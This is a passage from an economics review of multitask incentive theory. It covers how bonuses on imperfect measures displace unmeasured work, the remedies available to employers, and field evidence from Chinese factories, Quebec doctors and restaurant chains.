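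*Incentives Between Firms and Within* sets out a simple version. The agent takes two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The list *f* = (*f*₁, *f*₂) gives the value of a unit of each action to the principal, and *g* = (*g*₁, *g*₂) gives the amount by which each unit raises the measure. The agent's cost is ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂², so more of one action does not make the other harder, and neither side minds risk. At a bonus rate of *α*, the agent chooses *a*₁ = *αg*₁ and *a*₂ = *αg*₂. The surplus is then

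*α*(*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) − ½*α*²(*g*₁² + *g*₂²),

and the rate that makes it largest is

*α* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²), or *f*·*g*/|*g*|² for short.

The table works out three cases. The last column gives the surplus if the principal could simply order the best actions.

| What is wrong with the measure | *f* | *g* | Best rate | Agent's actions | Surplus | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
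| It omits a useful task | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| It also rewards useless gaming | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| It also rewards harmful gaming | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

When the measure omits a useful task, the principal loses half of the possible surplus, but the best bonus rate is still 1. A weaker bonus would reduce the measured work without increasing the omitted work, because the tasks do not compete and the agent would not do the omitted task even without a bonus. The numerical example with competing tasks has the same *f* and *g*, but there the agent would do some of the omitted task unpaid, and effort on the measured task reduces that work. Without noise, the best rate in that example is 0.5. An incomplete measure is therefore not enough to justify a weak bonus. An employer also needs to know whether people were doing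 the unmeasured work before the bonus, and whether the bonus would crowd it out.

When gaming also raises the measure, a weaker bonus helps even though real work and gaming don't compete for the agent's effort. At a rate of 1, the agent does one unit of each, and their combined cost equals the whole benefit. Halving the rate halves both actions but cuts the agent's cost by three quarters.

Harmful gaming can reduce the best bonus rate to zero. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose leaders planned in 2008 to increase American sales drastically and promised executives and engineers lucrative rewards for meeting targets. Employees could meet the targets by improving the cars or by cheating. Cheating seemed much easier, so they masked the emissions of the company's diesel engines. If cheating does as much harm as honest work does good, and both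 raise the measure equally for the same effort, the formula gives a bonus of zero. But Baker's agent has no intrinsic motivation, so without a bonus he stops doing honest work as well. A zero bonus therefore only limits the damage in this case, while the homeowner's fixed price gets a good day's work.

*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) shows that adding risk to the model changes the denominator to |*g*|² + *rσ*². Noise lowers the rate further, but removing it does not correct the distortion. A measure can be closely correlated with what the principal wants and still be a bad basis for pay. For example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run.

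*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows how much surplus is lost to distortion. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus achieves a share cos²*θ* of the possible surplus, where *θ* is the angle between the vectors *f* and *g*. In the first two rows of the table, the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is one half. The best bonus rates differ because gaming inflates the measure in the second row, making each unit of measured performance worth less.

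The angle is unreliable when doing one task makes another easier or harder for the agent. In Budde's example, only the first of two tasks is valuable to the principal, but doing some of the second makes the first easier. One measure tracks only the valuable task, while the other counts both equally. Based on the angle, we would expect the second measure to achieve half of the possible surplus, but it achieves three quarters, because the principal wants the agent to do some of the second task anyway. If the agent is cautious enough, the distorted measure is the better one to pay on, even though both have the same signal-to-noise ratio by the usual definition. An employer therefore has to judge a measure by the work people do when they are paid on it, not only by how well it matches the firm's goals.

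In Baker's 1992 model, the agent adapts to circumstances that the employer cannot see, and an imperfect measure leads the agent to work hard in the wrong circumstances. Holmström and Milgrom showed that their framework can accommodate this model by treating effort in each set of circumstances as a separate task. The difference between the two models still matters in practice, because lowering a bonus brings back neglected work only if people are willing to do that work unpaid.

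### How fragile are the best contracts?

In Proposition 1, a 10-cent change in the contractor's tastes can destroy the value of the job. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, found a similar weakness in a different model, where a firm employs a manager to oversee several projects that can be substitutes or complements. The best incentive schemes in this model are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes in the underlying conditions can make the manager's effort collapse.

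This happens because the manager's payoff curves upward at low levels of effort and downward at higher ones, so the best choice is either no effort or a lot of it. If these two options are almost equally attractive, a slight change in costs or rewards can make the manager switch from one to the other. Bond and Gomes also found that the manager concentrates effort too heavily on some of the projects and takes too little risk as a result.

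Fragility makes it risky to treat any calculated bonus rate as exact, but it does not always favour a flat wage. The homeowner's fixed price is also fragile when the contractor is almost indifferent between the tasks. If he clearly prefers a sensible balance between them, a small error in the bonus shifts only a little of his time.

### Other reasons for fixed pay

Fixed pay is common, but it is weak evidence for the multitask theory because employers may have other reasons for it. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledged that in home remodelling, owners often change the design during the work, and each change would cancel the agreed completion date that a bonus would depend on. A standardised commercial building probably needs fewer changes, so the contrast between homes and commercial buildings fits this explanation as well as it fits the multitask theory. A better test would compare jobs where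 design changes are equally common but quality is easier to check in some than in others.

Employers may also watch the work. Holmström noted in his Nobel slides that a fixed wage is ideal if employers can verify what an agent does, since they can require the right actions and leave the agent with no risk. Prendergast (2000), in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, built on this idea to give a different account of when firms pay bonuses. In settled work, firms know what workers should do, so they assign tasks and monitor them. In uncertain work, firms know less, so they let workers decide what to do and pay them by output to discourage them from misusing that freedom.

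The monitoring account predicts more performance pay in uncertain settings, while the one-task formula predicts less. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes the standard test of the trade-off between risk and incentives, which looks for weaker incentive pay where conditions are more uncertain. Prendergast argued that the monitoring account explains parts of the evidence better than the standard model. Without referring to neglected tasks, it also explains why a clerk is paid a salary.

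Pay can depend on performance even without a formula. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied bonuses that depend on a manager's judgement and that no court could enforce. The firm keeps its promise to pay only because it values the continuing relationship. Better objective measures can strengthen these promises by making the relationship more valuable, or undermine them by giving the firm a good alternative if it breaks them. A researcher who looks only for written bonus clauses would wrongly conclude that these employees have no incentives.

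Reputation also gives people a reason to improve their measured results. Kaarbøe and Olsen pointed out that a teacher without any bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a higher salary or a better choice of classes. Where outsiders can see the agent's true contribution, the desire for a good reputation provides some of the motivation that a bonus would, so the employer can pay a weaker one. But where reputation depends on a misleading signal, the employer may need a stronger bonus on another measure to draw the agent's attention away from that signal. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, the best bonus can therefore rise as the measure becomes more distorted, the opposite of Baker's result for a single period.

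## What can an employer do besides weakening bonuses?

A weak bonus protects unmeasured work, but the employer gives up the extra measured work that a strong bonus would bring. Holmström and Milgrom treated the bonus rate as one of several instruments. An employer can also change who does which tasks, who owns the equipment and what else workers may do during the day. Later economists added bonuses based on a manager's judgement and scoring rules that workers cannot predict. An employer who can use one of these has less need to keep bonuses weak, and so less reason to worry when a rival raises its own.

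### Splitting the job

Suppose the homeowner has a bigger job and hires two contractors, each like the first. If she pays both a fixed price, they supply sixteen hours between them. She asks them to spend nine hours on care and seven on the schedule, and by the same formula as before, the day's work is worth 900 dollars. Offering both a bonus for progress would again make the work worthless.

She can do better by giving them different jobs. One contractor spends his eight hours on care for a fixed price. The other works only on the schedule, so a bonus can't draw him away from care. He earns a bonus of about 38 dollars for each hour's progress, so he works almost twelve hours. Leaving risk aside, the day now yields about 979 dollars after deducting for his extra fatigue.

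Holmström and Milgrom derived this kind of arrangement in a model with two identical workers and many small tasks, some harder to measure than others. Their Proposition 5 is that the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. Any bonus large enough to draw effort carries a fixed cost in risk, and the employer pays that cost twice if two workers share a set of tasks. If each worker takes some of the tasks alone, they can work the same hours and get the same work done, but only one of them bears the risk of each task.

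Propositions 6 and 7 cover how to divide tasks between two workers. A worker in this model can move time freely between tasks, so all of one worker's tasks must pay the same for an extra hour. That rate has to be higher for a worker with longer hours, and the cost of risk grows with the square of the rate. It therefore costs less to give hard-to-measure tasks to the worker with shorter hours and a lower rate. The best plan gives one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak bonuses and a lighter load, and gives the other the easily measured tasks, with strong bonuses and more work. Although the workers start out identical, treating them identically is optimal only if all the tasks are equally hard to measure for the time they take.

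Holmström and Milgrom admitted that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks. A factory can hire a mechanic to look after the machines, and a school might have different teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking. But a machinist can always work faster by neglecting detail, and no one else can attend to that detail for him. The homeowner's plan has the same weakness, since the contractor hurrying to finish the tiling also controls how straight the tiles are.

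The result also depends on technical assumptions. If the job consists of a few large tasks of equal length, the two workers may end up with equal hours, and then every way of dividing the tasks is equally good. If luck affects two tasks in the same way, giving them to different people can be better, because the employer can then compare their results and cancel out some of the luck.

### Giving the worker the asset

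Proposition 2 concerns the upkeep of whatever the worker uses, an unmeasured task that nobody can separate from the measured one. A delivery driver, for example, divides the day between making deliveries, which bring in money now, and looking after the van, which preserves its value. The takings are easy to count, but the change in the van's value is so hard to assess that accountants usually write off a fixed amount each year.

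If the firm owns the van, the driver is in the home contractor's position. Any bonus on takings leads him to stop looking after the van, so as long as upkeep matters enough, the best contract is a fixed wage. If the driver owns the van, he benefits from the upkeep himself and would spend the whole day on it without a share of the takings, so a contractor who owns the asset needs a strong incentive to produce.

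Suppose the driver is content to work eight hours and tires beyond that as the home contractor did. Suppose also that *t*₁ hours of deliveries bring in 100√*t*₁ dollars and *t*₂ hours of upkeep preserve 50√*t*₂ dollars of the van's value. An employee on a fixed wage follows instructions, spends 6.4 hours on deliveries and 1.6 on the van, and produces a surplus of about 316 dollars. A driver who owns the van and keeps all the takings works almost ten hours, divided in the same proportion, and produces a surplus of about 334 dollars after a deduction for fatigue.

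But the owner carries the risk of a slow week and of a van that loses its value. Ownership is better in this example if that risk costs him less than about 18 dollars a day. In general, under Proposition 2, independent contracting is better when the worker is not very cautious and both output and asset value have fairly little noise. Otherwise employment is better. Ownership protects only unmeasured tasks whose benefits go to the owner. For example, owning the van gives the driver no added reason to train newcomers for the firm.

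### Evidence from sales forces and restaurants

Makers of electronic components often employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (Anderson, 1985) studied 13 of these manufacturers across 159 American sales districts. Firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople in districts where a salesperson's performance was harder to evaluate, and in those that demanded a lot of work besides selling.

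Both findings fit Proposition 2. If sales are hard to attribute to one person, a contract that depends on them is risky, so employment becomes more attractive. An independent representative also has no reason to do work that benefits only the manufacturer, such as promoting a new product that will take years to sell.

Holmström and Milgrom added that, of the factors in Williamson's rival theory, such as training useful to a single firm, only confidential information was significant. The original studies provide more support for that theory. Anderson and Schmittlein (1984), in *Integration of the Sales Force*, found that firms were more likely to employ their salespeople directly where assets were more specific to the relationship and where performance was harder to evaluate. Anderson concluded that the data generally supported Williamson's approach, and explained the main finding as firms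 replacing commission with surveillance. That explanation is close to Prendergast's monitoring account, which does not depend on any task being neglected. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need data on the neglected work, such as customer satisfaction under each kind of sales force.

The fast-food evidence has a similar gap. At the time of Krueger's (1991) study, *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, chains such as McDonald's ran about 30 per cent of their restaurants themselves, with much weaker incentives for managers than for franchisees. Krueger compared staff pay in company-owned and franchised restaurants because company managers have less incentive to supervise their staff. Assistant and shift managers earned 9 per cent more in company-owned restaurants, and full-time crew earned 2 per cent more. The higher wages may partly make up for the weaker incentive to supervise,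 but the comparison doesn't show whether a profit bonus would lead company managers to neglect the restaurant.

*Residual Claims and Incentives in Restaurant Chains* compares the productivity of franchisee-owned and company-owned restaurants, using confidential data from the 2007 American census of retail trade. Among restaurants with full table service, those owned by franchisees were clearly more efficient. Among limited-service restaurants, which include fast food, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The study's explanation is that limited-service work follows set routines, which leaves the manager less to decide. If so, the strong incentives of fast-food franchisees, Holmström and Milgrom's most striking example, achieve less than the theory suggests, at least in measured efficiency.

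### Forbidding competing activities

An employer can also encourage a task by removing activities that compete with it for the worker's time. In Propositions 3 and 4, a worker divides time between the firm's work, which the firm measures with some noise, and private activities that benefit only the worker. The firm can forbid a private activity but cannot limit the time spent on it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal telephone calls much more easily than a rule limiting them to 2 per cent of the day.

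Suppose an hour of a consultant's time is worth 40 dollars to her firm, and she could also see private clients during office hours. Seeing private clients is worth 60 dollars an hour to her at first, and that rate falls steadily by 20 dollars for each hour she spends with them. She will see them until another minute with them is worth no more to her than the bonus she would earn by spending it on the firm's work.

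If the bonus rate is 40 dollars an hour, she spends one hour on private clients. That hour is worth 50 dollars to her and costs the firm 40, so the firm should allow it and pay her a correspondingly lower salary. If the bonus rate is 10 dollars, she spends two and a half hours on private clients. Those hours are worth 87.50 dollars to her but cost the firm 100, so the firm should forbid them. In this example, the firm should ban private clients whenever the bonus rate is below 20 dollars.

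More generally, the stronger the bonus, the more freedom the worker should have (Proposition 3). Noisier measures lead to both weaker bonuses and more prohibitions (Proposition 4). Holmström and Milgrom saw the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also expected people who work from home, where rules are hard to enforce, to depend more on performance pay. A firm may forbid a more valuable private activity and allow a less valuable one, because workers would be tempted to spend too long on the more valuable one.

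This gives a second explanation of the sales-force evidence. If a firm can forbid its own employees to sell other manufacturers' products but can't easily impose the same rule on independent representatives, it should employ salespeople where their results are hard to measure. Prohibition is less useful when the firm wants the competing task done. A school can forbid its teachers to give private lessons during the day, but it can't protect class discussion by forbidding them to teach arithmetic.

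### Bonuses based on judgement

An employer can also reward unmeasured work with the unenforceable bonuses described earlier, which depend on a manager's judgement. Baker and colleagues worked out how large such a bonus can be. The firm promises a bonus *b* for good work and decides after seeing the work whether to pay. Breaking the promise saves *b* once. But the worker then never believes such a promise again, so the firm loses the profit *V*(*b*) that it would have earned in every later period. At a discount rate of *r* per period, those profits are worth *V*(*b*)/*r* today. The promise is therefore credible only if

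*V*(*b*)/*r* ≥ *b*.

In their numerical example, the ideal bonus is 1, the full value of the worker's contribution. A firm with a discount rate of 5 per cent can credibly promise all of it. At 7 per cent, the largest credible bonus is about 0.89, and at 10 per cent no bonus is credible. A firm that might soon close or lose the worker behaves like one with a high discount rate. The promise is also less credible when the worker could earn more elsewhere, because the firm then profits less from employing them.

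At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, about half of a worker's income came from a piece rate and the rest from a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. These bonuses came to roughly twice the company's net income after tax, so it had a strong incentive not to pay them. The company's president said in 1975 that the system would not work if employees did not trust the management. Baker and colleagues argued that the piece rate helped because it made the workforce so productive that the firm had a lot to lose by withholding the bonuses.

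Baker and colleagues interpreted events at IBM in the opposite way. As the prospects of its mainframe business worsened, IBM ended its policy of lifetime employment and began to judge its business units by figures such as revenue, profit and cash. In their interpretation, informal promises were worth less because less future profit was at stake. They offered both cases as illustrations of the model, and neither is a test of it.

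A supervisor's rating can also become a distorted measure, because a worker who knows what the supervisor likes to see may concentrate on that. *Performance Measure Congruity* extends the model to jobs with several tasks, where subjective rewards are still not always credible.

### Keeping the scoring rule vague

Students who don't know which questions will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when an employer should similarly keep workers unsure which task will count more toward their pay. In the model, the employer can measure both tasks and wants a balance between them. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which.

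If the employer announces equal rates for both tasks, the worker does only the easier one. A higher rate for the harder task would correct this, but the employer does not know which task the worker finds harder. Letting workers choose between two contracts does not solve the problem either, because the contract that pays extra for task 2, meant for workers who find that task hard, is even more attractive to those who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues proved that no set of announced linear contracts gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

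Alternatively, the employer can toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task counts for more. A worker who dislikes risk then protects himself by working on both. Suppose one task takes 10 per cent more effort per unit than the other, the coin decides which of the two is paid, at a rate of 1, and the worker's risk aversion *r* is 4. He supplies about 0.24 units of the easier task and 0.22 of the harder one. If the employer instead announced an equal rate for both tasks that drew the same total effort, counting each unit of the harder task as 1.1, he would supply 0.48 units of the easier task and none of the harder one.

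The coin flip adds risk, so the employer has to compensate the worker for it. Ederer and colleagues showed that an announced rule is better than a vague one if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker is not cautious enough to hedge, or if the employer's wish for balance is weaker than the worker's preference between the tasks. A vague rule works best when workers only slightly prefer one task and strongly dislike risk, and when luck has little effect on the measures or affects both in the same way.

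Ederer and colleagues also exclude complicated pay formulas from the comparison, because such formulas would be hard to describe and hard for workers to understand. In principle, an announced nonlinear formula could give the worker the same incentives as the coin toss at lower cost.

Their practical examples are mostly proposals. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in how England's National Health Service assessed its hospitals, which had learned to game a published list of indicators. American law schools responded to the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings partly by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates, and the magazine signalled that it would disclose less of its method. Neither example shows that vagueness worked. A vague rule also cannot protect a task that has no measure, because workers know that their pay will never depend on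 it.

### Measuring the neglected task

The most direct remedy is to find a usable measure of the neglected task. If time spent on one task comes entirely out of the other, a strong bonus on the first requires an equally strong bonus on the second. When the second task is hard to measure, a strong bonus on it exposes the worker to a lot of risk, so the employer keeps both bonuses weak. A better measure reduces that risk and lets the employer strengthen both.

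The same happens when tasks compete only partly. The table uses the earlier example of two equally valuable competing tasks and varies only how well task 2 is measured.

| Noise in the measure of task 2 | Bonus rate, task 1 | Bonus rate, task 2 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable measure | 0.42 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 16 times the variance of task 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
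| 4 times the variance | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| The same variance | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| No noise | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.94 |

If the employer can measure task 2 perfectly, the best bonus on task 1 almost doubles, to the 0.8 that the one-task formula recommends. Yet effort on task 1 falls slightly, because the agent is now busy with task 2. The stronger bonus keeps the agent from neglecting task 1. An employer who judged the new scheme only by output on task 1 would think it had failed.

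These gains assume that the new measure responds to real work on task 2. If workers can game it, it is a distorted measure in Baker's sense and should carry a weaker bonus. A new measure can also undermine a firm's informal promises. Baker and colleagues showed that a good but imperfect measure can make all of these promises impossible to believe, even one that would otherwise have produced the ideal level of effort.

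## What have experiments with workers found?

To find out how far a bonus damages the unmeasured part of a real job, a researcher has to measure work that the employer can't. The researcher also has to do this secretly, because people tend to take more care when they know someone is checking their work.

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) report an experiment in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. It is probably the most direct test of the 1991 theory on ordinary employees.

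### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

The factories made clocks, alarms and GPS devices, and the 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging components into clock modules. Managers counted how many units each worker finished. To check quality, they sampled at most 5 per cent of the units and kept no record of who had made them, so a worker who hurried ran almost no risk of being held responsible for mistakes. The researchers hired inspectors to examine every unit, out of the workers' sight or after the workers had gone home, and to record each worker's mistakes hour by hour. The workers did not know that they were part of an experiment.

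The experiment had nine sessions, most about three days long. On the first day everyone worked as usual. On the second, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. On the third day the two groups swapped. In one clock session, workers averaged about 600 pieces an hour on the first day, and the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each piece above 700. Bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

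The experiment produced 2,272 hourly records. Workers produced 16 per cent more per hour with the bonus than with the thank-you letter, and their defect rate was 72 per cent higher. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number she could have made. Packing an alarm, for example, involves several steps that can each go wrong.

The direction of the quality effect is more certain than its size. In about a quarter of the hourly records there were no defects at all. Hong and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the defect rate, and because zero has no logarithm, they first added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, an hour that goes from no defects to a 1 per cent defect rate counts as an enormous jump. If just 6 hours in 100 had changed in this way and nothing else had, the analysis would have given the same 72 per cent. (Even that figure is a loose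 reading of a 0.72 rise in the logarithm, which taken literally means that the rate doubled.)

The plain averages differed much less. The defect rate was 1.2 per cent with the thank-you letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. This rise of about a third narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for other added constants and for the defect rate. It seems safe to say that quality fell, but not to use the 72 per cent figure as a measure of how much.

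In an earlier version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) reported different figures for the same experiment, with the bonus raising output by 25.6 per cent and defects by 61.3 per cent. The underlying estimates did not change, but the 2013 figures compare the bonus with the first day, while the 2015 figures compare it with the thank-you letter. The later comparison is better because output also rose by about 9 per cent when workers received only the letter.

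### Flat wages and piece rates

About half of the workers normally earned a flat hourly wage, and the rest earned a piece rate. The bonus had very different effects on the two groups.

| | Flat hourly wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 64 | 62 |
| Rise in output, bonus compared with thank-you letter | 29.0% | 3.7% |
| Share of bonus hours in which workers reached the target | 87% | 31% |
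| Average defect rate with thank-you letter | 2.37% | 0.123% |
| Average defect rate with bonus | 3.16% | 0.125% |
| Estimated rise in defects | 97% | Not significant |

Hong and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the 1991 model. A worker on a piece rate already has a reason to work fast. If each extra unit of effort adds more cost than the last, and by a growing margin, the same extra bonus draws less extra speed from her than from someone on a flat wage, so it displaces less care. The basic model does not predict this. In the earlier worked example, where costs contain only squared terms, raising the bonus rate by 0.1 shifts effort by the same amount whether the rate starts at 0.3 or at 0.5. The factory results therefore fit the theory only with an added assumption about how the cost of effort rises.

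One simpler explanation is that a worker who expects to miss the target has no reason to hurry. Workers on piece rates missed it in about 70 per cent of the hours when a bonus was on offer. The model excludes such cases by assuming that the worker beats the target. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (August 2026) examines a similar problem through a six-week field experiment in the live-chat customer service of a very large company. It tests whether a uniform bonus for a broad category of tasks leads workers to favour the ones on which they think they can earn it. If so, a bonus can distort effort even among the tasks it is meant to encourage.

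The piece-rate workers also did different jobs. They all worked on clock parts at two of the five factories, and they made very few mistakes to begin with. Hong and colleagues argue that each factory chose its pay system to suit its main products, not the minor jobs in the experiment, so the pay system should be unrelated to how managers checked those jobs. That argument is reasonable, but wedging clock parts still isn't comparable with packing alarms.

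The "not significant" result for piece-rate workers does not show that their quality held up. Their defects rose by an estimated 31 per cent compared with the first day, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 57 per cent to a rise of 119 per cent, a range that includes the 97 per cent rise estimated for flat-wage workers. The bonus also made piece-rate workers only 3.7 per cent faster, so there was little diversion of effort to find. If they had traded care for speed at the same rate as the flat-wage workers, their defects would have risen by about 12 per cent, far too little for this experiment to detect. We therefore don't know whether they would have protected quality under a bonus that made them hurry.

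The claim about piece-rate workers became more cautious over the years. The 2013 abstract reported that their output rose slightly "without affecting quality". Hong and colleagues (2017) described the trade-off between quantity and quality for these workers as statistically insignificant. In the journal article, Hong and colleagues (2018) claimed a significant trade-off only for workers on a flat wage.

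The flat-wage result is still the more important one for the multitask theory, because the theory's advice is mainly for employers thinking of adding a bonus to a salaried job. Workers on the flat wage took some care even though nobody could trace their mistakes and they weren't paid to be careful. According to the theory, this care comes from intrinsic motivation, and a bonus for quantity will displace some of it.

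The thank-you letter helps to rule out the explanation that faster work simply means more mistakes. Flat-wage workers produced 21 per cent more after receiving the letter than on the first day, and their defects did not rise when each worker is compared with herself. They could evidently speed up without becoming careless, but became careless when extra speed earned them money. The one-line letter also achieved about two-fifths of what the bonus did, at almost no cost. The evidence for it is limited, though. The effect lasted all day, but the experiment followed it for only one day, and because every worker received a letter of some kind, we don't know how much output would have risen without one.

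### When quality held up

Several earlier studies had found that bonuses for quantity did not harm quality. Hong and colleagues think that many of them studied work whose quality was in fact measured. Hossain and List (2012), for example, ran an experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, on jobs where managers could observe quality. Workers who received a bonus for quantity did not make more mistakes. In Edward Lazear's study of American windscreen fitters, output rose under piece rates, but a fitter who botched a windscreen had to replace it at his own cost.

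Chetty, Saez and Sandor ran an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* in which the journal paid referees for sending in their reports on time. The referees became much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knows who they are, did not change, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

In all these cases, someone could trace poor work to the person who did it. Pay did not formally depend on quality, but a worker who let it slip could lose money, standing or perhaps the job. An employer worried about a neglected task may therefore not need a measure good enough to base a bonus on, as long as workers expect someone to notice poor work.

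In the experiments in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), workers on a piece rate for quantity produced better-quality work than those on a flat wage. They argue that workers don't know how well an employer can check quality, so they treat the pay scheme as a clue. A firm that can't check quality would be unwise to pay by the piece, so an employer who offers a piece rate probably can.

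Suppose that half of all firms can trace bad work, and that 80 per cent of these firms pay piece rates, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A new worker who knows nothing else about her employer should then infer an 80 per cent chance that it can trace her mistakes if it offers a piece rate, and a 20 per cent chance if it offers a flat wage. If the penalty for bad work is large enough, the piece rate makes her more careful, even at a firm that checks nothing.

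This works only if most firms that can't check quality avoid piece rates. If they all adopted them, workers would learn nothing from the offer. People who know their employer well should also learn less from it. The workers in Fujian had seen how rarely anyone inspected their work, and their factories sometimes paid similar bonuses in busy seasons, so a one-day bonus gave them little reason to expect closer checks. Hidden monitoring can therefore explain why quality held up in one set of experiments and fell in the other. A direct test would keep the bonus the same and vary only what workers believe about inspection.

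Gratitude is another possible explanation. Hong and colleagues mention a study by Hossain and Li in which workers did better work in return for a high piece rate, although quality did not affect their income. Any gratitude the workers in Fujian felt for a bonus worth 40 per cent of their pay did not stop them from making more mistakes.

Hong and colleagues also review experiments that bear on the dispute over test-based pay for teachers. In Kenya and India, bonuses for teachers raised pupils' results on the rewarded measures and did not harm their results on the others. When another experiment paid the pupils themselves for academic performance, unrewarded learning suffered among low achievers but not among high achievers. The findings from Kenya and India count against the opponents of test-based pay but do not settle the dispute, because researchers can check for harm only in what they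 can measure, and the opponents mainly feared harm to things like curiosity that tests don't capture.

### Weaker fees for doctors in Quebec

The theory implies that incentives should be weaker, and in 1999 the Canadian province of Quebec weakened them for some of its medical specialists. Most specialists had earned a fee for each service. Under the new scheme, a specialist received 300 dollars for each half-day of hospital work plus, on average, about 41 per cent of the old fee for each service that still carried one. Most follow-up visits no longer earned a fee. The scheme was optional, and a hospital department could switch only if its doctors voted for the change unanimously.

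Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, compared 423 specialists who switched with 1,697 who kept the old fees, using billing records and yearly surveys of working hours from 1996 to 2000. Before the reform, the doctors who later switched provided about 15 per cent fewer services than the others and spent more time teaching, so a scheme with lower fees unsurprisingly appealed to them. To keep these differences out of the result, Dumont and colleagues compared the change in each doctor's work after the switch with the change among doctors who had not switched.

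Doctors who switched reduced their billable services by 6.15 per cent and their hours with patients by 2.57 per cent, so the time per service rose by 3.81 per cent. Dumont and colleagues treat longer services as a possible sign of better care, but admit that the measure is crude. It includes the time between patients and does not measure whether patients recovered sooner.

Time spent on teaching and administration, which the old fees did not reward, rose by 7.9 per cent. The doctors who switched had been spending 8.3 hours a week on these duties, so this was a modest gain of about 40 minutes. In the simple averages, time on these duties fell after the reform both for doctors who switched and for those who did not. It fell less for those who switched, and teaching accounts for the whole difference.

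These changes are all in the direction the theory predicts. But the reform both lowered the fees for seeing patients and paid doctors a daily rate that covered hours spent on teaching and administration. Doctors may have taught more because seeing patients now paid less, as the multitask advice assumes, or because teaching now paid something. An employer who can't reward the neglected task at all should expect a smaller effect.

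The daily payment did not cover research, which hospitals or government grants typically pay for. Average research time fell from 4.7 hours a week to 3.6 among the doctors who switched, and from 3.1 to 3.0 among the others. These averages are not adjusted for other differences, and in most of the records doctors reported no research, so a few people could account for the fall. Still, it looks like effort substitution again, because once the province paid for time spent teaching, a doctor who spent that time on research gave up the payment.

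### Professors who leave

*Multi-Task Agents and Incentives* (De Philippis, 2021) used a natural experiment at university level to study what happens when professors face stronger incentives to do research. Professors moved effort from teaching to research, as Kerr and others had long suspected they would. The stronger incentives also led weaker researchers to leave, a change in staff that a three-day experiment couldn't show. In De Philippis's estimates, good researchers tend to be good teachers, so those who left were, on average, weaker teachers too.

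One of these effects hurts students and the other helps them. For example, a department of ten professors might have an average teaching rating of 7.0, with two rated 5.0 and the other eight averaging 7.5. After the change, the eight would spend less time on their lectures and slip to 7.2. The two weak teachers would leave, and the department would replace them with people who also rate 7.2. The department's average would rise to 7.2 even though everyone who stayed taught worse. Researchers would therefore report harm to teaching if they followed individual professors, but an improvement if they compared the department's ratings before and after.

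Both would be right about this department. But the professors who leave may well teach somewhere else, and their new students would then lose what the old ones gained, so universities can't all improve their teaching this way.

### Did the bonuses pay off?

To set a bonus rate, an employer needs to know how much unmeasured work the bonus displaces and what that work is worth. The experiments mostly measure the displacement. The Fujian results can at least show how valuable quality would have to be for the bonus to do harm.

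Suppose a flat-wage worker makes 100 units an hour with the thank-you letter and 129 with the bonus, and can make one mistake on each unit. At the average defect rates in the experiment, her mistakes rise from about 2.4 an hour to 4.1, so the bonus brings 29 more units and 1.7 more mistakes. It lowers the value of her output only if one mistake does more harm than about 17 units do good. A badly folded instruction sheet, one of the possible mistakes at the alarm factory, can't do that much harm, but a loose circuit might if it keeps an alarm silent during a burglary.

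Hong and colleagues found that output still rose after subtracting the defects, whichever way they calculated it. They did not study whether the bonuses were profitable, but the factories would probably not have wanted to keep paying them on top of unchanged salaries. A bonus worth 40 per cent of base pay that raises output by 16 per cent increases the wage cost of each unit by about a fifth. A permanent scheme could combine the bonus with a lower salary.

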